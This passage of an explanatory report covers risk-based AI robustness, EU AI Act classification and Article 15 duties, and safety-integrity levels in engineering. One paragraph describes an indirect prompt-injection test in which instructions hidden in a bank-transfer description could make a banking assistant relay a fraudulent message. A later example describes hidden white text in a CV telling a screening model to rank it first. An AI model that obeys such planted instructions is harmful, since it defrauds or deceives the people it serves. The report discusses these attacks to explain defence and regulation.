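# Risk-based AI robustness: how rules set the requirements and how organisations prioritise the work

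## What robustness is and why the effort is scaled to risk

An AI system is robust when it keeps a stated level of performance while its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. Robustness matters because systems that do well in testing often do worse in use, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner, customers start writing in another language, or somebody tries to fool the system. Guarding against such changes takes money and staff time, and no organisation can guard every system against all of them. Laws, technical standards and company policies therefore tend to take a risk-based approach, requiring more robustness where a failure would do more harm.

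### Three questions that define robustness

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness in machine learning as a relation between a target and a modifier. The target is robust if it changes by no more than a set amount (the tolerance) while the modifier changes over a given range (the domain). In everyday speech, robustness is a property of a thing by itself, so a coffee machine is robust if it rarely breaks down. Freiesleben and Grote argue that this everyday sense is too vague to work with in machine learning.

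In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if, for every value m in D,

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α

where Tₘ is the value the target takes once somebody sets M to m, and d measures the distance between the two values. The word "every" is strict. A single condition inside D that pushes the target past α breaks the claim, however well the system does across the rest of the range.

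Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*: an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity is added to the test images. The target is accuracy, the change is noise up to that severity, and the minimum sets the tolerance. They also warn that evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to others, which matters for any budget. A classifier that stays accurate under noise may still fail in fog.

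Even the first question takes some thought, because "performance" can mean several things that conflict. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a video filter for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The videos the filter lets through should almost all be harmless, even if it misses many other harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms so long as its system catches most thieves. Each operator would need a different measure of performance to stay stable.

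The answer to the third question depends on risk. Freiesleben and Grote observe that a model supporting clinical decisions deserves a much lower tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Even if both models faced equally large changes in their inputs, the clinical model's performance would have to stay more stable.

### Natural and adversarial changes

Natural robustness concerns unintended changes, such as noise, new equipment or a different population. Freiesleben and Grote recount a field study in Thailand of a model that detects the eye disease diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The model had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists in development, but in the field it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light.

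Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes the security firm Blue41's test of the AI assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent two cents to a customer account and hid instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder then asked about recent transactions, the assistant could treat the description as a command and pass on a convincing fraudulent message. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material the system will read later instead of giving them to the system directly. Blue41 sells protection against such attacks and the account is its own, but any assistant that reads text from strangers is open to them.

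The two kinds of change need different tests. An attacker searches for the images a model handles worst, while poor light affects images regardless of how well the model handles them, so average performance is a much less useful guide to attacks. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, with six attack methods at three strengths each. The second detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American ones. Neither test would have revealed much about the problem the other examined. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both problems, while the EU's AI Act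 uses it only for unintended causes and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.

### Risk before and after protection

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A system that misspells names every day may therefore carry less risk than one that fails once a year and injures someone.

Inherent risk is the risk before protective measures are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose a hospital's dosing software proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, and a pharmacist who checks every prescription catches nine in ten of these errors. The inherent risk is one dangerous dose per 10,000 prescriptions, and the residual risk is one per 100,000. The residual risk stays that low only while the pharmacist actually checks. A manager who looks at residual risk alone could conclude that the software is harmless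 and remove the pharmacist's check.

### Why nobody maximises robustness everywhere

The simplest reason to scale the effort to risk is that robustness takes substantial resources. Owotogbe and colleagues note that thorough assessment can require so much computation, time and infrastructure that it limits how much anyone tests. Making a model robust takes even more. The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a typical step of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

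Their larger finding, and the one that matters for planning, is that each further percentage point of accuracy on attacked images takes much more computation than the last. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, their best model classified 74% of attacked images correctly. They estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Better algorithms would reduce that figure. They also predicted that accuracy would plateau near 90%. A small trial with people pointed to the same ceiling, because the attack alters roughly one image in ten so badly that the original label no longer fits.

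A second obstacle is that the possible changes are endless, and this difficulty is partly logical. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) considers a model that reads handwritten digits, and requires that whenever the model calls a realistic image a 2, it also calls every image within some fixed distance a 2. Suppose that one can turn any realistic image into any other through steps shorter than that distance, with every image along the way still realistic. If the model calls the first image a 2, it must call the next one a 2 as well, and so on along the chain until it calls a 7 a 2. Only behaviour that the model shows on all inputs, or on none, can meet the requirement.

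Hornischer's main theorem gives the same result without the assumption about small steps, using four general principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour. Developers can avoid this result by letting the safety margin vary from input to input or by making the guarantee probabilistic. Both options mean giving up a fixed margin for all inputs, so somebody has to decide where a wide margin matters most.

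### The disputed cost in accuracy

Some defences also seem to make a system worse at its ordinary work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with undefended ones on unaltered images, in four test settings that differ in the images and the attack. On average, the defended models trailed the best undefended model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the setting. This comparison is slightly unfair to the defended models, because many of them use weaker architectures. The gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points against undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture, and 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches were counted. Only two defended models beat their matched counterparts, both by less than half a point.

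Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this loss comes from the training methods of the time and is not inevitable. They measured how far apart images of different classes lie in four standard collections. Once they set aside a handful of mislabelled or very noisy examples, the smallest distances were three to seven times or more the size of the usual attack. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes lay 0.212 apart, while the usual attack moves an image by 0.031. The researchers proved that, with this much separation, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate on such data and robust, though those methods did not find it.

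The theory has since moved further in that direction. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, point out that some earlier results showing a conflict applied to linear classifiers, which can only separate classes with a straight cut. They studied classifiers that can draw any boundary, and analysed how far the boundary produced by adversarial training is from the ideal one, which gives the fewest possible errors. For an attack of size ε, this distance is at most a constant times ε where the ideal boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε where it has corners.

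However, for a finite sample, the guarantee needs on the order of ε⁻ᶜᵈ examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and C lies between 1.5 and 3. With ε at 0.1, C at 2 and only ten dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ examples, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the proof that a good classifier exists is still not much help to a team that has to train one in limited time.

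Practical methods are also improving. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the attack on training images close to the boundary between classes hardly affected robustness and could raise accuracy. Their training method, based partly on this finding, improved both accuracy and robustness over earlier methods on three image collections. The two sides of the dispute therefore look easier to reconcile. An accurate and robust classifier probably exists for many tasks, but most robust models available for download still lose some accuracy. Researchers have had the same debate about robustness to natural changes. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites experiments in which training against image corruptions lowered ordinary accuracy, along with the reply that this loss is avoidable when classes are well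 separated.

With AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, the cost tends to come from filters and permission rules, and it varies enormously:

- *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a test in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, by now an old model.
- *Kairos* (2026) presents a defence that puts some of an agent's actions on hold. With no attack under way the agent completed 51.7% of its tasks, against 53.3% without the defence. Under attack, on open-ended work, the price was much higher: 37.1% against 55.5%.
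- In *LivePI* (2026) a defence with seven custom rules brought successful attacks down to zero and got little in the way of ordinary work. But its designers wrote those rules for the risks in their own test environment, so the zero may not survive a move to another one.

A rough calculation shows when a defence is worth the accuracy it loses. On CIFAR-10, under the most common type of attack, Bunzel's defended models lost 7.6 points on ordinary images compared with matched architectures and classified 53.4% of attacked images correctly. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, and p is the share of images that attackers alter, the two models make equally many mistakes when 7.6(1 − p) = 53.4p, which makes p about 12%. If attackers alter fewer than that, about one image in eight, the defended model makes more mistakes in total. If an error under attack does ten times the harm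 of an ordinary one, the threshold drops to 1.4%, or about one image in seventy. Whether the defence is worthwhile therefore depends on the probability and severity of harm.

### Two decisions and four systems

Risk governs two separate decisions, which systems must be robust and how robust each of them needs to be. As Nolte and colleagues explain, only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk have to meet its robustness requirement, and those systems must reach an "appropriate level" of robustness, which the Act does not quantify. An organisation can get the first decision right and the second badly wrong, for instance by recognising that a medical device must be robust but then testing it only on clean images from the scanner it already owns. The second decision is complete only when the organisation has produced a robustness claim, a written statement specific enough to test.

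A fictional private hospital group that runs four AI systems illustrates how the two decisions work in practice.

- A chest X-ray triage tool moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologists' queue; if it fails, a patient with a collapsed lung may wait for hours behind people who are well.
- A CV-screening tool ranks applicants for jobs at the hospitals; if it fails, qualified people lose their chance of an interview and probably never learn why.
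- A customer-service agent answers questions about bills and can issue refunds without asking anyone; if it fails, the group pays out money it does not owe, or patients go without money that is theirs.
- A meeting summariser turns recordings of staff meetings into notes; if it fails, employees act on a decision that nobody took, or miss a task that somebody gave them.

The group could also have to answer for what the customer-service agent tells people. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press report, describes courts, regulators and insurers leaving businesses to pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

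## Working out which robustness duties the EU AI Act imposes

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, requires robustness only of high-risk systems. An organisation therefore has to classify each system before it can tell whether the law imposes a robustness duty, who bears it and when it starts.

Almost all of the duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter obligations. If the hospital group operates in the EU and bought all four of its systems, it is a deployer and its vendors are the providers.

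A deployer can become a provider without intending to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say this can happen when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital group began using its meeting summariser to rate employees' performance, which is a high-risk use, the group itself would have to make sure the summariser was robust enough for that use.

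### The classification procedure

The procedure starts with Article 5, which bans some uses outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. None of the hospital's systems does any of this, but one update to the summariser could change that. If its vendor added a feature that detected stress in employees' voices, the group would be inferring emotions at work, which Article 5 allows only for medical or safety reasons.

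Article 6(1) covers regulated products. It classes an AI system as high-risk if two conditions hold. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale.

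A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or fill the house with carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around the family's habits is not a safety component, because at worst it could leave people cold or raise their bill. The 2026 amendment wrote this distinction into the Act.

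The Commission's list of possible malfunctions includes robustness failures: wrong outputs, drift in performance and errors caused by an unforeseen data format. A provider may therefore have to work out how a disturbed input would affect people before it knows whether the Act requires it to guard against that input.

Article 6(2) also classes the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk, whether or not a regulated product is involved. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a tool as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the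 Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertisements show the tool ranking job applicants.

Finally, Article 6(3) exempts systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single file format.
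- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their health or performance at work. These systems are always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

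General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most assistants, have separate rules in the Act.

### Where the hospital's systems fall

The chest X-ray triage tool is a medical device, and EU law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis. That makes it high-risk under Article 6(1).

Medical devices are still in Section A of Annex I, where the Act's requirements apply in full. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved only machinery to Section B, where the requirements come mainly from the sector's own law. However, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of the high-risk requirements, including those on robustness, where a sector's law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects,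 so the triage tool's vendor cannot yet be sure of its final list of duties.

The CV-screening tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. It ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data, which counts as profiling. The vendor therefore cannot claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, however carefully a human recruiter reads the results.

The customer-service agent is neither a regulated product nor on the list. Its mistakes cost money, and the Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss from the dangers that make something a safety component. The agent must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect this duty, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the group let the agent judge which patients were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments,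 it would probably count as credit scoring, which is on the list.

The meeting summariser, used as intended, belongs to the lowest category, for which the Act sets no robustness requirement.

| System | Legal category | Reason | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage tool | High-risk | Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| CV-screening tool | High-risk | Recruitment is a listed use, and ranking is profiling | 2 December 2027 |
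| Customer-service agent | Transparency duties only | Not a regulated product or a listed use | Does not apply |
| Meeting summariser | Minimal risk | Not a regulated product or a listed use | Does not apply |

Two of the four systems therefore have no robustness duty under the Act. But one of them is the only system that strangers might talk into paying out money, so the group would be unwise to assume that a system needs no testing because it is not high-risk.

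### Dates, older systems and fines

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Most of the standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and none on robustness.

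Both dates may apply to the triage tool, because Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. If a vendor markets the tool to emergency departments, it might be high-risk by both routes. The amendment says such a system follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but it ties each date to a route and does not state which date applies when a system is high-risk by both, so a careful vendor would plan for the earlier one.

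Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The amendment makes clear that selling a single unit before then also exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells its first copy of a triage tool in July 2028, an identical copy bought by a private hospital in 2031 does not have to meet Article 15, though the hospital could still demand the same robustness in its contract. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

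Under Article 99, a provider whose high-risk system breaks the requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts. The amendment extended this rule, except for prohibited practices, to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above that size. For a vendor with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, this cut the maximum fine for an insufficiently robust product from €15 million to €3 million.

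### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 contains the robustness requirement. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment did not change it.

Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure against attacks to an "appropriate level", and it must keep performing "consistently" over its whole "lifecycle". The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the variance of a metric over time could measure consistency. Suppose one triage tool catches 94%, 95%, 94% and 95% of collapsed lungs in four successive months, while another catches 99%, 99%, 99% and 81%. Both average 94.5%, but the standard deviation is 0.5 points for the first tool and 7.8 for the second. Low variance is not sufficient, though, because a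 tool that caught exactly half of the collapsed lungs every month would have zero variance.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that the same model can look more robust under one metric than under another.

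Article 13 is the most useful provision for a buyer. It requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might change it. The hospital group can expect the triage tool's vendor to disclose, for example, that the tool does worse on images from portable scanners, if the vendor knows this or could foresee it.

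Paragraph 4 deals with unintended failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings, and the provider must take both technical and organisational measures. Redundancy is one option. For instance, if the triage tool crashes, radiologists could keep working by reading the scans in the order they arrived.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Systems that keep learning in use must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The CV-screening tool, for example, might keep retraining on the careers of people the hospitals hired. It would get no data on how the applicants it ranked low would have done, so an early mistake about, say, nurses who trained abroad may never be noticed. Nolte and colleagues note that feedback can also affect a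 model that has stopped learning. Applicants might learn what the tool ranks highly and rewrite their CVs to match, until the CVs no longer resemble the ones it trained on. The specific rule in paragraph 4 does not cover such a model, but they think the general requirement in paragraph 1 may.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against attacks by outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, output or performance. The defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also address attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, including the poisoning of training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

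The Act does not specify which weaknesses are specific to AI, so Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness disappears when the AI model is replaced with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. For example, an applicant might add a line in white text to a CV telling the model to rank it first. A program that counts keywords would not follow the instruction, so this weakness is specific to AI. If the applicant instead hid fifty copies of the word "cardiology", the keyword counter would also give the CV a higher score, so that weakness would not be specific to AI.

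Throughout Article 15, the duty applies to the whole system, whereas machine-learning research mostly tests models. A vendor therefore can't show that its product withstands noise by testing only the neural network. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component separately, including sensors, databases and interfaces, and then combine the results.

### How much robustness is enough

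The phrase "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 seems to allow moderation, while "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 seems to require the maximum. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification. On their reading, the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one.

That sounds extreme, but Articles 8 and 9 limit what "possible" means. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so nobody has to invent a new defence. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life, and several of its rules bear on robustness:

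- It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.
- The provider must strike an appropriate balance between the various requirements. It need not ruin a system's accuracy to make it slightly more robust.
- The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.
- The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand.

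Suppose the triage tool detects 95% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners and 91% on images from portable ones. If a well-known training technique would close most of that gap without reducing accuracy, the vendor should use it, even if it could argue that 91% was acceptable. If the only available technique lowered the detection rate on fixed scanners by five points, the vendor could reasonably leave the gap as it is, provided that the remaining risk is acceptable and the instructions mention it. On this reading, a provider has to be able to explain why it didn't improve the tool further, even when the tool already performs respectably.

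Article 9 supports this reading. Besides requiring an acceptable residual risk, it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", without mentioning cost. A provider that wants to argue that only larger companies could afford a fix would have to rely on the state of the art or the idea of an appropriate balance, and no court has yet ruled on the limits of either concept.

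The standard for attacks seems slightly lower than the one for faults. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient", without adding "as possible", and Nolte and colleagues treat the difference as meaningful. Their explanation is that providers largely control faults and the system's surroundings, while attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. This is a plausible reading of the law, but it does not mean that a hospital should worry less about attacks.

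A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements as far as it covers them, and so does compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, which governs digital products in general. However, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices, so the triage tool's provider cannot use that option. Neither option satisfies the robustness requirement in paragraph 4.

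### How often the classification is unclear

A provider can work out its duties this way only if it can tell whether its system is high-risk. Early studies suggested that many could not. In 2023, the German institute appliedAI used drafts of the Act to classify 106 company AI systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in its sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases were concentrated in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

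Hauer, Krafft and colleagues reached a milder conclusion the same year in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*. They took AI projects from a German database, classified them with experts in law and computer science, and found that the first draft of the Act would regulate about 30% of them. They also often found it unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative, and both studies predate the Act's final wording, so their percentages are out of date. The exemption in Article 6(3) has probably settled some doubtful cases, but it has also created new ones, because somebody has to decide what counts as a "significant" risk.

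The European Commission's guidelines should help. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission promised the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow them.

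The draft has more than 450 numbered paragraphs, many of them examples, and should make common products such as CV-screening tools easy to classify. It is less likely to help with a general assistant that customers use for whatever they like. That classification depends on how consistently the vendor has described the product, so a new marketing campaign could change it.

### Whether the Act is really risk-based

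In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers supports regulating AI according to risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not do this. He says they rely on fixed categories with little empirical evidence behind them and do not weigh a system's risks against its benefits. For example, the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it treats the hospital's CV-screening tool, which ranks thirty applicants a year, as high-risk and does not treat its customer-service agent, which handles a million conversations, the same way.

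The best reply is that a list can be checked in advance. If each provider had to estimate its own risk, it would have an incentive to estimate low, and regulators would have to redo the calculation for every product. The Commission also reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses, based on criteria in Article 7 that include how widely a system is used, how easily its effects can be reversed and how much good it does. Ebers himself thinks the Act contains the tools to fix most of its faults.

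But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. An AI agent that buys stock for a chain of shops falls under none of them, whatever damage it might do, and covering it would take new legislation. The objection is therefore strongest for systems the list leaves out. For listed systems, Articles 8 and 9 restore much of the case-by-case judgement that Ebers finds missing.

A different complaint is that the Act demands too much, as Vera Lúcia Raposo argued of the draft in *Ex machina* (2022). The EU's legislators have since conceded part of this argument. In the amendment's preamble, they acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but attribute it to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, not to the requirements themselves.

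On robustness, the most convincing answer comes from the Commission's original impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote: a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". A competent maker of X-ray software would test it on several scanners even without the law, which is there for makers who would not. For the competent maker, the Act's extra cost is therefore mainly paperwork, which providers of regulated products may merge with what their sector already requires. This answer is weaker for small vendors of listed systems, which often have no such paperwork to merge. It is also weaker while there is no robustness standard, since a company can hardly budget for "as resilient as possible" without knowing what an inspector will accept.

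The deepest objection comes from the digital rights organisation Access Now, which argued in 2021, in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, that fundamental rights are not negotiable and that the law should protect them whatever a system's level of risk. Suppose the CV-screening tool wrongly marks down one applicant in a thousand because of a disability. An engineer might call that an acceptable residual risk, but the applicant has still suffered discrimination, and fair treatment of the other 999 does not make up for it.

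Defenders of the Act can answer that it leaves the applicant's other rights intact. Discrimination and data protection law still apply in full, and the Commission states in its draft that being listed as an example does not make a system lawful. The applicant could sue even if the tool met every requirement of Article 15. EU law also allows proportionate limits on most rights. No test can prove that a system will never discriminate, so any rule about testing has to tolerate some error rate.

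This reply works as long as the "acceptable" level is used only to decide when a product may go on sale, and never to excuse harm to a particular person. It does not settle who decides what is acceptable. An outside body will normally check the judgement of the triage tool's vendor. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need such a check, so the vendor of the CV-screening tool assesses its own product, and the applicants have no part in the decision.

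## How safety engineering, medicine, banking and government set robustness by risk level

The EU AI Act puts a CV-screening tool and an X-ray triage tool in the same high-risk category. Safety engineers, aviation and medical regulators, bank supervisors and the Canadian government instead use several risk levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Their schemes differ in what determines the level, what evidence of robustness each level requires, and who checks that evidence.

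### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety engineering deals with electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a circuit that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2010 edition gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a numerical failure target.

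| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers set the level by how much the safety function must reduce the inherent risk to reach an acceptable residual risk. Suppose the pressure in the boiler would become dangerously high once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The shutdown circuit may then fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it, which makes it SIL 2.

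A higher SIL also requires stricter software methods and a more independent assessor. At SIL 1, a colleague who did not do the work can assess it, while at SIL 4 a separate organisation must do so.

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, replaces the calculation with three ratings. Its 2018 edition has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

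### From a braking hazard to its level

Suppose a car has an automatic emergency brake that recognises obstacles with a camera and a neural network. One of its hazards is that it brakes as hard as it can on a motorway when the road ahead is clear. The manufacturer might rate this hazard as follows:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). The car behind could crash into the braking car at high speed and kill somebody, so the rating is S3.
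- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It does not measure how often the malfunction happens. The dangerous situation here is motorway driving with another vehicle close behind. If this makes up between 1% and 10% of driving time, the rating is E3.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the people involved can avoid the harm. The driver behind has very little time to react. If fewer than 90% of drivers would manage to avoid a crash, the rating is C3.

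A table in the standard converts each combination into a level. Adding the three numbers gives the same result if none of them is zero. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. The braking hazard scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so preventing it is an ASIL C requirement.

This is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. A manufacturer that expects its customers to spend more than a tenth of their driving time in dense motorway traffic would choose E4 and arrive at ASIL D. Two competent teams can therefore rate the same hazard differently, but each must write down its assumptions, so an assessor can see where they disagree.

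The manufacturer must rate the hazard without counting the safety mechanisms it plans to build into the system. Suppose it adds a limiter, a simple program that stops the automatic braking once the car has slowed by 20 km/h. The hazard is still rated ASIL C, but the manufacturer may assign ASIL C to the limiter and a lower level to the neural network, as long as the network cannot interfere with the limiter. Engineers can check the limiter line by line, which they can't do with the network. But the limiter also makes the car brake less when there really is an obstacle.

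The ASIL determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. For random hardware failures, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour at ASIL C and fewer than 10⁻⁸ at ASIL D. The assessor must come from a different team at ASIL C and from a different department or organisation at ASIL D.

However, ISO 26262 covers only faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. If the network mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a lorry, the car brakes even though nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such cases. It requires manufacturers to search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has no levels like the ASILs. Natural robustness is therefore largely outside the scheme's precise levels. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements both standards with guidance on AI in vehicles.

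### Why failure targets transfer poorly to learned components

The numerical targets come from experience with hardware. Manufacturers can measure how often electronic parts wear out or break across thousands of identical units, and one unit usually fails independently of the next. A neural network fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, and it normally fails on the same input every time, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

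Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in good conditions and one in 20 on rainy nights. In a city where 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen on rainy nights, it misses about one in 500 overall. In a city where 20% do, the same network misses about one in 93, which is more than five times the failure rate.

Ordinary software has the same property, and IEC 61508 requires more rigorous development methods at higher levels instead of a calculated failure rate. Engineers must specify precisely what the program should do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, review that code and test every branch. None of this works well for a learned component. Developers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Reviewers cannot tell whether a network meets a requirement by reading its millions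 of numerical weights. Testing every branch reveals little because a single image can run almost all of a network's code. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly, as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards.

Redundancy, the traditional way to reach a demanding target, also helps less with neural networks, because networks trained on similar images tend to fail on the same ones. If two sensors each independently fail once in 100 uses, both fail at the same time once in 10,000. But if one network misses one pedestrian in 100 and a second network misses half of those, both fail once in 200 encounters, fifty times as often. Confirming a rate as low as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would also take an impossible amount of testing, so a manufacturer cannot rely on measurement alone.

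The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC addressed these problems in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. It classifies each use of AI by its relation to the safety function:

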